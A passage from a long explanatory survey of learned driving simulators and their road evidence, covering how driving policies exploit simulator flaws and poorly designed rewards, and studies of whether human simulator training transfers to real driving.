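The policy trains on the current view from a car that is out of position, paired with the steering that would correct it. It does not receive the future frames, so it has to learn to recover using only what a real camera could show.

According to the companion post, anchoring makes the simulated world change to fit the recorded future. If the recorded driver went through a junction, the generated video has to make that possible, for instance by turning a traffic light green. This is useful for teaching a car to return to its lane, but probably less useful for teaching the consequences of a bad decision, because every simulated drive leads toward a moment when a human driver was safely on the road.

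### The 2025 tests and field trial

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compared three policies: one that only imitated recordings, one trained with reprojection and one trained in the learned simulator. The imitation-only policy had the lowest open-loop error but passed only 5 of 24 simulated lane-centring tests, while the other two passed all 24.

Open-loop error was clearly misleading here. Both simulator-trained policies got perfect scores on the tests, so the tests could not show which simulator was better. The company then compared the policies using two months of driving data from 500 users. Drivers had the reprojection-trained policy engaged for 48.1 percent of the distance they drove, and the policy from the learned simulator for 52.5 percent.

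This trial is real evidence of transfer because it used ordinary cars on public roads, and very little other work on learned simulators has such evidence. The evidence is narrow, since only the steering was learned and a person supervised all of it. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the share depends on their roads and habits as well as on the policy. Schäfer had already put the share for the whole fleet above 50 percent before comma.ai shipped its first policy from the new simulator. The 52.5 percent therefore means little by itself, and the useful result is the 4.4-point difference within the trial.

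Engagement does not measure safety, because drivers may happily use a system that steers smoothly for thousands of kilometres before it fails to brake for a stationary lorry. In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA's early information is that the cars may not have responded adequately to vehicles that were stopped, slow or merging in front of them.

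The investigation has not established the cause of the crashes. 凤凰网 cautions that a device can be powered on without openpilot controlling the car. The investigation also covers about 30,000 devices from three hardware generations, which have run policies trained in several different ways. The crashes therefore can't be used to judge learned simulators, but they concern the kind of rare failure that an engagement figure would miss.

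### openpilot 0.11

The company moved its released software to the new method in two stages. In *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the learned simulator supplied the correct actions, replacing a hand-written planner that had needed careful tuning. The images still came from reprojection. In version 0.11 (2026), the learned simulator supplied the images too. The company says this was, to its knowledge, the first robotics agent shipped to real users that was "fully trained in a learned simulation".

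Only part of comma.ai's driving software learns by driving in the simulator. One network processes the images, and comma.ai trains it to recognise lane lines, road edges and the car ahead without having it drive in the simulator. A second, small network chooses the actions and practises there. The software also retains a separate fallback for the car ahead.

The main improvement was in speed control, which makes sense because the simulator could now show the car well ahead of or behind its recorded position. In a simulated test on an empty motorway, the new policy settled at a suitable speed more confidently than earlier policies did from different starting speeds, including a standstill. The company also reports better reactions around parked cars. Among users of the daily test version, the learned speed control became more popular than openpilot's conventional cruise control.

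All of this comes from the company's own release notes. They support the claim that customers liked the new speed control, which is more than most simulator research can show, but they don't include intervention or crash rates from before and after the change.

### Waymo's World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 had already been trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so the simulator can draw on far more than Waymo's own recordings. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

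The Waymo World Model produces laser scans as well as camera images, because Waymo's cars use both. Engineers can change how the car drives, for example to see whether it could have safely gone ahead where it originally yielded. They can rearrange the road, the signals and the other road users, or describe new weather or a new scene in words. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

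Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its driving software for rare events and to test it more rigorously. The announcement does not separate training from testing, and it reports no measured effect on road driving. Waymo's cars had driven almost 200 million miles without a human driver at the time of the announcement, but that mileage is not evidence of what the new simulator contributed.

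### NVIDIA's OmniDreams and AlpaSim

NVIDIA's simulator divides the work differently from comma.ai's. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a network that only generates the video, while a separate open-source program, AlpaSim, tracks where everything is. The policy sends its planned path to AlpaSim, which moves the car and produces a plain diagram of lane lines and boxes as seen from each camera. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic video, using its previous frames for continuity and a text prompt for weather and time of day.

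This gives engineers more control, since they can place a box where they want a lorry to appear. It also means that other drivers may behave unrealistically even when the video looks realistic, because their movements come from recordings or a separate traffic model. The size of the behaviour gap depends on that source.

OmniDreams was trained on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Its images stay realistic when the car leaves the recorded path, which is a major advantage over reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA replayed the same drives through OmniDreams and through NuRec, its simulator based on Gaussian splatting. Both were about equally realistic close to the recorded path, but NuRec's images got much worse further away.

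NVIDIA intends OmniDreams for both training and testing, but the published experiments mostly concern testing. In one, four policies drove 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, and finished in the same order in each. The technical report overstates this result by calling it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world. NuRec is itself a simulator, so the result belongs to the lowest grade of evidence. Three of the four policies were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one cameras, so their order was easy to guess. The comparison also counted incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works well and a generated world is least needed.

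NVIDIA also adapted the OmniDreams network itself into a policy that predicts a path. The policy learned from recordings and did not practise inside the simulator. It collided in 4.2 percent of 574 AlpaSim scenes, compared with 6.9 percent for Alpamayo 1.5, a model about five times its size. Collisions from behind accounted for most of the difference, at 3.0 percent compared with 5.3, while the rates of front collisions were similar, at 0.9 and 1.0 percent. If the cars behind follow recorded paths and cannot brake, many of the collisions from behind may be due more to the simulated traffic than to the policy.

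AlpaSim is nevertheless becoming a common benchmark. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the research organisation KE:SAI, announces a public competition in AlpaSim that KE:SAI runs with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab. In November, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reported that a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, trained in under a day on eight processors, had beaten both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. None of these AlpaSim results comes with a matching measurement on a real road.

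### Reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes

One large project, *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does report a road test. It used reconstructed scenes to train policies on dangerous moments that ordinary recordings rarely contain.

They begin with a policy trained by imitation and run it through recorded scenes in a simple simulator, noting where it would hit something or leave the road. They rebuild those scenes with Gaussian splatting. A second model, trained on recorded traffic, then generates new paths for the other road users, and the researchers can steer it towards cut-ins and near-misses. One recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations. They then train the policy on these variations by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour, similar to the anchor that Cornelisse and colleagues used in self-play.

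The team tested several kinds of extra training on rare, dangerous scenes rebuilt from the nuPlan recordings:

| Extra training | Success rate (%) | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Imitation of rare recorded scenes | 74.5 | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare recorded scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| The same, driving in reconstructed scenes | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
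| The same, with generated traffic | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

More exposure to recordings of dangerous scenes hardly changed the success rate. Letting the policy act in those scenes helped, and generated traffic helped much more. But generated traffic also reduced progress from 56.7 to 47.7, so some of the extra safety seems to come from more cautious driving.

The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, starting from a policy trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's own simulator, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 percent, which is the project's headline figure and its best one. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 percent.

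On roads in Shanghai, the retrained policy drove about 200 kilometres without a safety intervention, while the original needed one because it tried to accelerate as a car began to merge into its lane. The retrained policy had practised cut-ins, so this is where it should improve, but a difference of one event is almost no statistical evidence that it did. Even if both policies needed an intervention every 200 kilometres on average, each would have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without one. At the usual 95 percent level, zero interventions in 200 kilometres is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 67 kilometres.

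Kashyap Chitta, a researcher on the project who writes as kashyap7x, says in *World Modeling for Physical AI* that this kind of practice took millions of hours of processor time, much of it for reconstruction, and that the reinforcement learning could make only relatively small adjustments to the policy. The scenes extend only a few metres around the recorded path, so each practice drive is short. *World Engine* reports that its generated pedestrians and cyclists are not yet very realistic, and that the method cannot find a type of danger that nobody has recorded. Repeating the whole process also tended to make the smaller research policy unstable.

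### Drift over long simulations

Generated video removes the 4-metre limit, but a learned simulator accumulates small errors, as an imitating policy does. This happens because the simulator trains on real frames but in use has to continue from its own generated frames. Schäfer describes how this can make longer simulations diverge, and proposes rewarding the simulator for whole realistic sequences instead of single steps.

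NVIDIA measured the effect with a score that compares the statistics of generated and real video, where lower is better. Over a 20-second drive, the score for successive five-second stretches rose from 95.5 to 151.0, 202.5 and 268.4. The final score was 409.2 with an earlier version of the training, but even with the newer version, the images are much less realistic at the end than at the start. Waymo also says that quality is harder to maintain in longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow street, and offers a more efficient version of its model for them. comma.ai's simulations last seven seconds, which is hardly enough time for such a negotiation.

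### Motion that only partly follows commands

A simulator can also produce realistic video that shows the car moving incorrectly. If the policy steers half a metre to the left but the generated view shifts by only 40 centimetres, the policy may learn to steer too hard in a real car. This dynamics gap arises in the generated images, so inspecting a tyre model won't reveal it.

To reduce it, comma.ai has the network predict each frame both with and without the commanded motion, then exaggerates the difference:

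prediction = without + 2 × (with − without).

A multiplier of 1 gives the ordinary prediction. The company commanded sideways movements and speed changes, estimated the resulting motion from the generated video, and found that the exaggerated version followed the commands significantly better.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues point out in *ReSim* that world models trained only on recordings of expert driving struggle to represent hazardous or inexpert actions, because those recordings rarely contain them. A policy in training makes many such mistakes. If the policy steers towards a kerb, the world model has seen few examples of what happens next, and it may generate a road that bends to match the steering.

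OmniDreams is also limited when it simulates several cameras, because it generates 16 frames at a time and the policy must commit to a path for 533 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 7.4 metres in that time. This version is therefore poorly suited to simulating sudden events, since the policy cannot react within each half-second. In the comparison with NuRec, NVIDIA slowed the policies' planning to match this interval.

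### Invented events

The main attraction of these simulators is that they can generate situations nobody has recorded, and these are also the hardest to check. Engineers can compare a generated motorway with thousands of real ones, but they have no such reference for a car driving through a flooded street or meeting an elephant.

A simulated event can look realistic but train a policy to behave wrongly. In NVIDIA's system, for example, a text prompt can cover the road with snow, but AlpaSim calculates how the car moves. Unless an engineer also reduces the grip in AlpaSim, the car will brake on snow as if it were dry tarmac, and a policy trained on enough of these scenes could learn to drive the same way on both. In a system like comma.ai's, a single network generates both the scene and its changes, so there is no separate grip setting to correct.

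Another version of OmniDreams can animate an unusual object that an engineer has inserted into the first frame. It receives no instructions about how the object should move, and infers the motion from what it has learned from other video. Waymo and NVIDIA illustrate such events with clips and still images. Viewers can judge from these whether a tumbleweed looks real, but not whether a real one would move out of the car's path in time.

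## Shortcuts and exploited rewards that simulators teach

A driving policy can do well in a simulator by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but not on the road. For example, if the correct action always comes with a smear in the image or a row of cones, the policy can respond to that cue and ignore the traffic. Rewards can also teach a policy to take risks if the points for progress outweigh the penalty for a crash.

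The training score looks good in all these cases, so developers need other tests to find the fault. They can remove an input, move the car, change the simulator, or compare open-loop scores with closed-loop scores, where the policy's own errors accumulate.

### Flaws in the image that give away the answer

comma.ai's reprojection simulator had to fill in whatever the original camera could not see. If the simulated camera is half a metre to the left of the real one, that leaves a strip of invented background along the left edge of every nearby object. The strips widen as the car moves further from the recorded path. The correct action in that position is to steer right, back towards the path, so the side and width of the strips give the answer away.

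*Learning to Drive from a World Model* reports that policies exploited flaws of this kind. Real images contain no such strips, so a policy that relied on them would receive the signal for "on the path" wherever it was in the lane and would not correct its position.

The company's remedy was to limit how much the policy could know about the image. During training, comma.ai adds random noise to the features, the list of numbers that the image network passes to the network that chooses the action. If the signal in a feature has S times the power of the noise, the feature can carry at most

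½ log₂(1 + S) bits.

With S = 3, each feature could carry one bit, so 700 features could carry 700 bits, roughly the limit comma.ai set. An uncompressed colour picture of only 128 by 256 pixels contains about 786,000 bits, so the image network has to discard almost everything. Because comma.ai trains it to recognise things like lane lines and other cars, strips of invented background should be among the first details it drops.

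There is some evidence that the noise works. The policy trained with reprojection passed all its lane-centring and lane-change tests in MetaDrive, a simulator with ordinary computer graphics and none of these flaws, so it cannot have depended on them completely. But comma.ai published no comparison with a policy trained without the noise, so the noise may not be the reason it passed.

In *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai argues that learned simulators solve the problem more thoroughly, because more data and computation make their images more faithful and because a policy smaller than its simulator "won't cheat". The claim about images is reasonable. The claim about policy size is doubtful, and comma.ai reports no experiment that varies it. A small network cannot memorise every quirk of a simulator with 2 billion parameters, but a shortcut only requires it to detect one quirk that correlates with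 the right answer, such as whether a smear is on the left or the right, and that is much easier than driving.

Learned simulators may teach shortcuts too. In comma.ai's simulator, the same recorded future shapes both the images and the "correct" path. If an image contains a trace of a green light before the light changes, a policy could learn to rely on that trace, which real camera images would not contain. comma.ai has not reported a policy doing this. One test would be to generate the same drive with two different futures and check whether the policy's actions diverge before the visible scenes do.

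### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Imitation can produce shortcuts even from perfect images. Suppose a recording, at ten frames a second, includes a 30-second wait at a red light. The car stays stopped in 299 of the 300 frames and sets off in one. A policy that has learned "if stopped, stay stopped" is right 99.7 percent of the time without using the traffic light. Its open-loop score is almost perfect, but in a closed-loop test it stops at the first red light and never sets off again.

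Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described this in 2019 as the inertia problem. In the same year, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named the general fault "causal confusion". In their example, a network whose input includes a dashboard brake light learns to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that turns on the light. Copying the previous action is the same mistake. Steering changes so little in a tenth of a second that the last command often predicts the next one better than the road does.

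The obvious remedy is to remove the misleading input, but the planner then loses any useful information that input carried. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner for CARLA to imitate PDM-Lite, a hand-written expert program. The planner receives a list of exact object positions instead of images. In early trials, it drove worse when it also received its own speed. They attribute this to causal confusion, so they left speed out.

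The planner then seems to have inferred its speed from the speed limit. When a pedestrian was crossing the road, raising the limit from 50 to 120 kilometres an hour made the planner brake over a longer distance and stop closer to the pedestrian in its planned path. A car already moving slowly on a fast road might therefore ease off the brakes, or even accelerate, to match the braking it was trained on.

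The planner also used the car's heading as a cue that the road was clear. The researchers placed the car behind roadworks with traffic approaching in the other lane, then rotated it by hand. In all four scenes they tried, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving at a rotation of about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming traffic was still there. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a car that has begun to turn always has a clear road ahead. Training on randomly shifted and rotated positions reduced this effect but did not remove it.

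### Moving the obstacles in CARLA

Because the planner works from a list of objects, Gerstenecker and colleagues could move one object without changing the rest of the scene. They moved the roadworks into the opposite lane, and then to the right of the car's own lane. Both times the planner swerved as if the roadworks were still ahead. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road, the planner did not swerve. It had apparently learned a fixed response to a row of cones rather than a general concept of an obstacle.

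The planner also made the same swerve regardless of the car's distance from the roadworks, so when the car started closer, the planned path ran into them.

In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the policy's car. The planner slowed before the parked car had moved, in response to an arrangement of parked cars that appears nowhere else in CARLA, though the braking resembled good hazard anticipation. Once the car was within 6 metres, the planned speed jumped to 36 kilometres an hour with the parked car still in place. In CARLA, the approaching car's speed determines when the parked car moves, so braking early delays the event and puts the planner in a situation absent from its training.

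These tests examined planned paths in a few chosen scenes, so they do not measure how often such failures happen. They do rule out poor graphics as the cause, because the planner was given exact object positions.

The planner also did well on CARLA's usual measure, the driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. It scored 92.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes about 150 metres long. On much longer routes in Town13, it scored 28.6 on a version of the measure that adjusts for distance, and 13.4 when its training data excluded that town. Some of the drop from 28.6 to 13.4 may reflect less varied training, because almost 40 percent of the original data came from Town13.

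### Steering towards the route markers

Many policies in CARLA navigate using target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why policies trained only by imitation stayed on course when they would be expected to drift. When they replaced the target points with simple commands such as "turn right", average route completion fell from 84 to 56 percent, and route deviations rose from zero to 0.86 per kilometre.

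When cars were forced out of their lane, their planned paths bent towards the nearest target point. The policies were recovering by steering towards that point, which happened to be in the middle of the road, rather than by responding to the road itself.

Steering straight toward the next target point works when the point is close and the road is straight. If a car is 15 metres before a right-angled corner and its target point is 15 metres beyond it, a straight line between the two passes 10.6 metres inside the corner. At night in an unfamiliar town, two of the policies that Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger examined planned paths that cut across into the opposing lane. A real car could use this shortcut only if its map and its estimate of its own position were both accurate to well within a lane's width.

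### Experts who know too much

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that several such faults come from the expert program that the policy imitates. CARLA's experts have privileged information that the policy lacks. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry, the policy sees no reason for the braking and may learn to associate it with something irrelevant. The expert also knows every vehicle's exact speed, so it can pass safely with very little room, while a policy that copies it with a small error will scrape the other car. The expert follows a detailed route, but the policy gets only a single target point.

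The team rewrote the expert so that it ignores road users outside the policy's camera view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across traffic. They then changed how the policy uses its target points. The table shows driving scores on Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Set-up | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
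|---|---|---|
| Original expert and policy | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the policy can observe | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Component that added the target point late removed | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The rewritten expert made the largest difference on the long routes. It drove no better than the old one, since both scored 73 on Longest6 v2, but it was easier to learn from. The final gain on the long routes was 1.4 points, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

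With less pull towards the target points, the policy did worse on one measure. It left its route more often because it no longer returned quickly to the route after an error, a weakness that the shortcut had hidden.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a larger version with more data and sensors, which scored 62 on Longest6 v2. On the long routes in Town13, its distance-adjusted score was 14.7 with training data from that town and 4.0 without, compared with 58.5 for the original expert. A policy can still depend heavily on training data from the test town after several shortcuts have been removed.

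### When a crash still pays

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, but someone has to write the reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked published rewards by comparing a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards the team could evaluate gave the crash a higher total. One of the seven came from a racing video game, and the team agrees that it should not have to meet road-safety standards.

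One of these rewards was for crossing a roundabout in CARLA. Every tenth of a second, the car earns its speed in metres per second, up to 5, and loses 0.1 for the time taken. A collision costs 10, and leaving the lane costs 1. Knox and colleagues assumed a 125-metre route, a steady 5 metres per second and a time limit of 50 seconds, which gives these totals:

| Trip | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
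| Arrives safely | 250 × (5 − 0.1) | 1,225 |
| Crashes halfway | 125 × (5 − 0.1) − 10 − 1 | 601.5 |
| Stays parked | 500 × (−0.1) | −50 |

The car loses 11 points for the crash and earns them back in less than a quarter of a second of driving. Staying parked would score higher than crashing halfway only if the collision penalty exceeded 661.5.

This reward can favour a risky manoeuvre even though arriving safely earns the most, because drivers rarely choose between a certain crash and a certain success. Suppose the car is halfway along its route and can either take a tight gap now or wait five seconds for a safe one. Waiting loses 5 points, while a crash loses 11 points plus the 612.5 still to be earned. Ignoring discounting, taking the gap has the higher expected total whenever the risk of a crash is below 5/623.5, or 0.8 percent. With 5 metres left to drive, only 49 points remain, and the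 acceptable risk rises to 5/60, or more than 8 percent. The deterrent weakens as the car nears its destination because most of it comes from losing the reward for the rest of the trip.

The two rewards that ranked parking above crashing still penalised crashes very lightly. For each, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked would earn the same reward on average. Under the stricter one, that rate was one crash per 1.02 kilometres, about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

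Developers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. Early in training, a policy crashes on almost every attempt, so a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

### Waiting at green lights

Policies can also exploit a reward that is too generous for standing still. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) examines the reward used by Roach, a well-known CARLA planner, which rewards the car for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns the full reward. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many training runs eventually got past this, but the finished policies still approached green lights unusually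 slowly, apparently to increase the chance of reaching a red one.

With the same reward, raising the number of examples in each update, a routine training setting, from 256 to 1,024 cut the driving score from 34 to 2. On many routes the policy kept the car still and collected points for its good position and heading.

Their alternative pays only for progress along the route. At each step the reward is

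r = C × p₁ × p₂ × … − T,

where C is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car is breaking a softer rule, such as the speed limit, in which case it falls below 1. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise, and any serious infraction ends the drive. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot gain anything by circling or waiting. With 1,024 examples per update, this reward produced a driving score of 38, and a policy trained on 300 million steps reached 64.

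This reward closes the waiting loophole, but it would fail the parking test because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none. The researchers deliberately kept T small to avoid discouraging a beginner policy from setting off.

### Driving around the red light

Sisask and colleagues trained self-play policies on a map of Tartu and found a loophole in how their simulator represented traffic lights. Each light was a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost points for touching the line while it was red. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars moved into that lane, drove around the line and crossed the junction on red without a penalty.

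The fault became visible when the team tested the policy in CARLA, which has its own check for red lights, and watched 110 of the violations. In about 16 percent, the car used the oncoming lane. The other 84 percent were much less alarming and came from a difference in definitions. The car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which was legal in training, but CARLA counts a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. A total count would not have separated these cases from the dangerous manoeuvre.

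The Tartu team suggests an extra penalty for driving through a junction while its light is red. This may not fully solve the problem, because GigaFlow's policy ran very few red lights in CARLA with a reward that seems very similar, and the team does not know why.

### Benchmarks that reward different driving

Scores used for testing can be as badly designed as rewards used for training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who built GigaFlow, point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so running the light can be an advantage. They reasonably present their policy's high scores on both benchmarks as a sign of its versatility, but a high nuPlan score does not show whether a policy stops at red lights.

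On long routes, CARLA's driving score can be higher for a policy that stops early than for one that finishes. Suppose each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7 and a policy commits one every kilometre. If it finishes a 12-kilometre route, it scores 100 × 0.7¹², or 1.4. If it stops for good after 3 kilometres, it scores 25 × 0.7³, or 8.6.

This distorts real comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues report that an older policy tested in Town13 completed 69 percent of its routes with training data from the town, compared with 50 percent without it. Its distance-adjusted score rose from 2.1 to 4.9 with the data, but its unadjusted score fell from 1.08 to 0.96.

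Replayed traffic also produces misleading scores. *Argus* (2026) tested a self-play policy among recorded cars, which hit it from behind in 147 scenes. After further training in recorded scenes, this happened in only 13. *Argus* calls these crashes an artefact of the test; on a real road, the driver behind would usually brake. Most of the improvement in the overall score came from reducing these crashes, and therefore from adapting to the test.

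Changing the traffic can also reveal that a policy depends on the drivers it trained with. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, with either a simple or a more detailed reward. It measured their at-fault collisions among other self-play drivers and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. More training alone did not close the gap in collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper recommends randomising the drivers' rewards, as GigaFlow does.

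### Which faults have appeared on real roads

Very few of these faults have a documented equivalent on the road. In the closest case, comma.ai's earlier policies had trouble settling on a motorway speed, but this came from a lack of practice rather than a misleading cue, and the company gives no road measurements of it. comma.ai also describes policies exploiting flaws in reprojected images, but reports no case of a car driving badly on the road as a result.

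Physical evidence comes from the 1:43-scale racing policy, which matched its rival in simulation but lost time on the real track, apparently because the simulator left out an effect.

The evidence for steering at target points, waiting at green lights, driving around red ones, and causal confusion in *PlanT 2.0* comes entirely from simulation. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect their findings to apply to camera-based policies in CARLA, but acknowledge that some may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert they used.

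Nguyen and colleagues added their CARLA data to the training of a policy that they tested on real recordings, and its scores rose slightly. The policy's score increased from 85.4 to 86.4 on one version of NAVSIM and from 28.3 to 31.4 on a harder version. On a Waymo benchmark of rare events, it rose from 7.51 to 7.76, compared with 8.10 for the human drivers. But the team used only the labels for what was in the simulated images, and left out the expert's driving because its style differed from that of the human drivers. The policy therefore could not learn the expert's habits from this data, and nobody has yet tested on a real road whether a policy that learned them would keep them.

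## What drivers trained in simulators carry to the road

Researchers can follow people from a simulator onto the road more easily than they can follow driving software. They train some people in the simulator, give others different training or none, and compare how the two groups drive. The comparison group is essential because people can improve without training. Novices get better with every week of driving, stroke patients recover, and people who repeat a road test often do better the second time. The best studies assign people to the groups at random.

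### Teaching teenagers to look back at the road

One of the clearest cases of transfer comes from teenagers with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Trial of Training to Reduce Driver Inattention in Teens with ADHD* (Epstein, Garner and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 152 drivers aged 16 to 19 to a programme called FOCAL+ or to a comparison programme. FOCAL+ targets one habit, looking away from the road for more than two seconds at a time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres in two seconds.

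The training took five sessions and had two parts. In the first, a computer screen showed a driver's view of a road above a street map. The teenagers had to find a named street, but when they pressed the space bar to enlarge the map, the road disappeared. An alarm sounded if they kept the map up for more than three seconds, or two seconds in a later round. In the second part, they drove a simulator with a wheel and pedals while counting symbols on the dashboard. Glasses tracked their eye and head movements, and the alarm sounded if they looked away from the road for more than two seconds. Those who scored poorly repeated the drive until they improved.

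The comparison group took a computer course in safe driving, then did the same kinds of search in the simulator without an alarm, according to *Simulated driving program reduces crash risk for teens with ADHD*, a press release from NICHD, the US child-health institute that helped fund the trial.

Cameras then recorded the teenagers in their own vehicles for a year. The researchers examined moments when the vehicle's motion changed abruptly, as it does in hard braking. Healio's *Driver training software program associated with fewer distractions in ADHD youth* (2022), a medical news report, gives the main results:

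| Measure | FOCAL+ | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: long glances per drive before training | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| Simulator: after one month | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Simulator: after six months | 15.7 | 27.0 |
| Road: abrupt movements with a long glance | 18.3% | 23.9% |
| Road: abrupt movements with a crash or near-crash | 3.4% | 5.6% |

The trained group's rate of crashes and near-crashes was 60 percent of the comparison group's (relative risk 0.60, 95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.89). The data are therefore compatible with a reduction of 11 to 59 percent.

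The relative risk of long glances on the road was 0.76, a reduction of 24 percent. The NICHD release gives the reduction as 76 percent, apparently because its writer mistook the remaining risk for the reduction. A 76 percent reduction would have lowered the rate from 23.9 percent to less than 6 percent.

The road percentages are shares of abrupt movements, not crash rates per driver or per kilometre. A group that often braked hard for harmless reasons would also have a lower share. The 40 percent reduction covers crashes and near-crashes together and may not apply to crashes alone.

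In the simulator a month after training, the two groups differed by 11.5 long glances per drive, but the trained group had improved by only 5.0. Most of the rest came from the comparison group, which had got worse by 4.9. The teenagers in that group had practised searching for streets and symbols at the wheel with nothing to interrupt them, which may have made them more comfortable with looking away. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show how much of the difference on the road came from the training helping one group and how much from the comparison programme harming the other.

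Even so, the effect carried over to ordinary driving, where no alarm sounded and the distractions were the teenagers' own. HCPLive, another medical news site, quotes the researchers as saying that earlier non-drug programmes for drivers with ADHD had not affected such outcomes on real roads. A newer programme, Drive-Fun, also uses real-time feedback and tries to make teenagers more aware of how ADHD affects their driving. *Reducing Driving Risk Factors in Adolescents with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* evaluated it during simulated driving, using eye tracking and a measure of attentional effort, so the results cannot show whether the training transfers to the road.

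### Teaching older drivers to check again

Two trials with older drivers similarly trained a single habit and corrected people when they neglected it. Teasdale, Simoneau and colleagues summarise both in *Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairments Show Less Driving Errors* (2016). In one, Matthew Romoser and Donald Fisher trained drivers to scan properly at junctions, which included taking "secondary looks" to check again for traffic after they had begun to move. In the other, Martin Lavallière and colleagues trained drivers to check their mirrors and blind spot before changing lanes.

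Both habits carried over to the road, and most of the trained drivers still had them in follow-ups two years later. The comparison groups, which received classroom-style teaching and drove the simulator without feedback, did not improve, so practice in the simulator was not enough by itself.

These studies tested near transfer, because the researchers looked for the same head movements on the road that they had taught. Casutt, Theill and colleagues (2014), in *The drive-wise project*, tested whether general simulator practice improves older people's overall driving. They randomly assigned 91 healthy drivers aged 62 to 87 to simulator training, attention training or no training.

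The simulator group had ten 40-minute sessions over five weeks. From session to session, traffic grew heavier, more simulated drivers broke the rules, and hazards such as a child running into the street became more common. Some sessions simulated night or fog. After each session, participants received feedback on their reaction times and errors. The attention group pressed a button in response to events such as a rock falling in front of an automatically driven motorcycle or a car ahead braking.

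Before and after training, everyone drove 25 kilometres around Zurich in their own car, with a driving instructor who did not know which group each driver was in. The simulator group's overall score improved by about half a standard deviation more than the attention group's. This is a moderate effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than suggested by the paper's title, which says that simulator training "increases real driving performance".

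Casutt and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the p-value would be just under 0.10, so the difference would not be significant. When they combined the two trained groups and compared them with the untrained group, the difference was not significant even on the one-sided test. They did not compare the simulator group alone with the untrained group, which would best show whether simulator training is better than no training.

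Dropouts also make the study's results less certain. Of the 39 people assigned to the simulator, seven (six of them women) left because it made them sick, and one left for other reasons. The analysis covers only those who finished, and they may have been unusually determined. They also drove about three times as far each year as the Swiss average for their age, so they had less room to improve.

### Different training, different gains

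An earlier trial led by Daniel Roenker found that simulator training and attention exercises improved different parts of driving. In *Speed-of-processing and driving simulator training result in improved driving performance* (2003), 48 older people did the attention exercises, which trained speed of processing, 22 had traditional driving lessons in a simulator, and 25 lower-risk drivers served as a reference group. All of them drove 22.5 kilometres on open roads before and after the training period.

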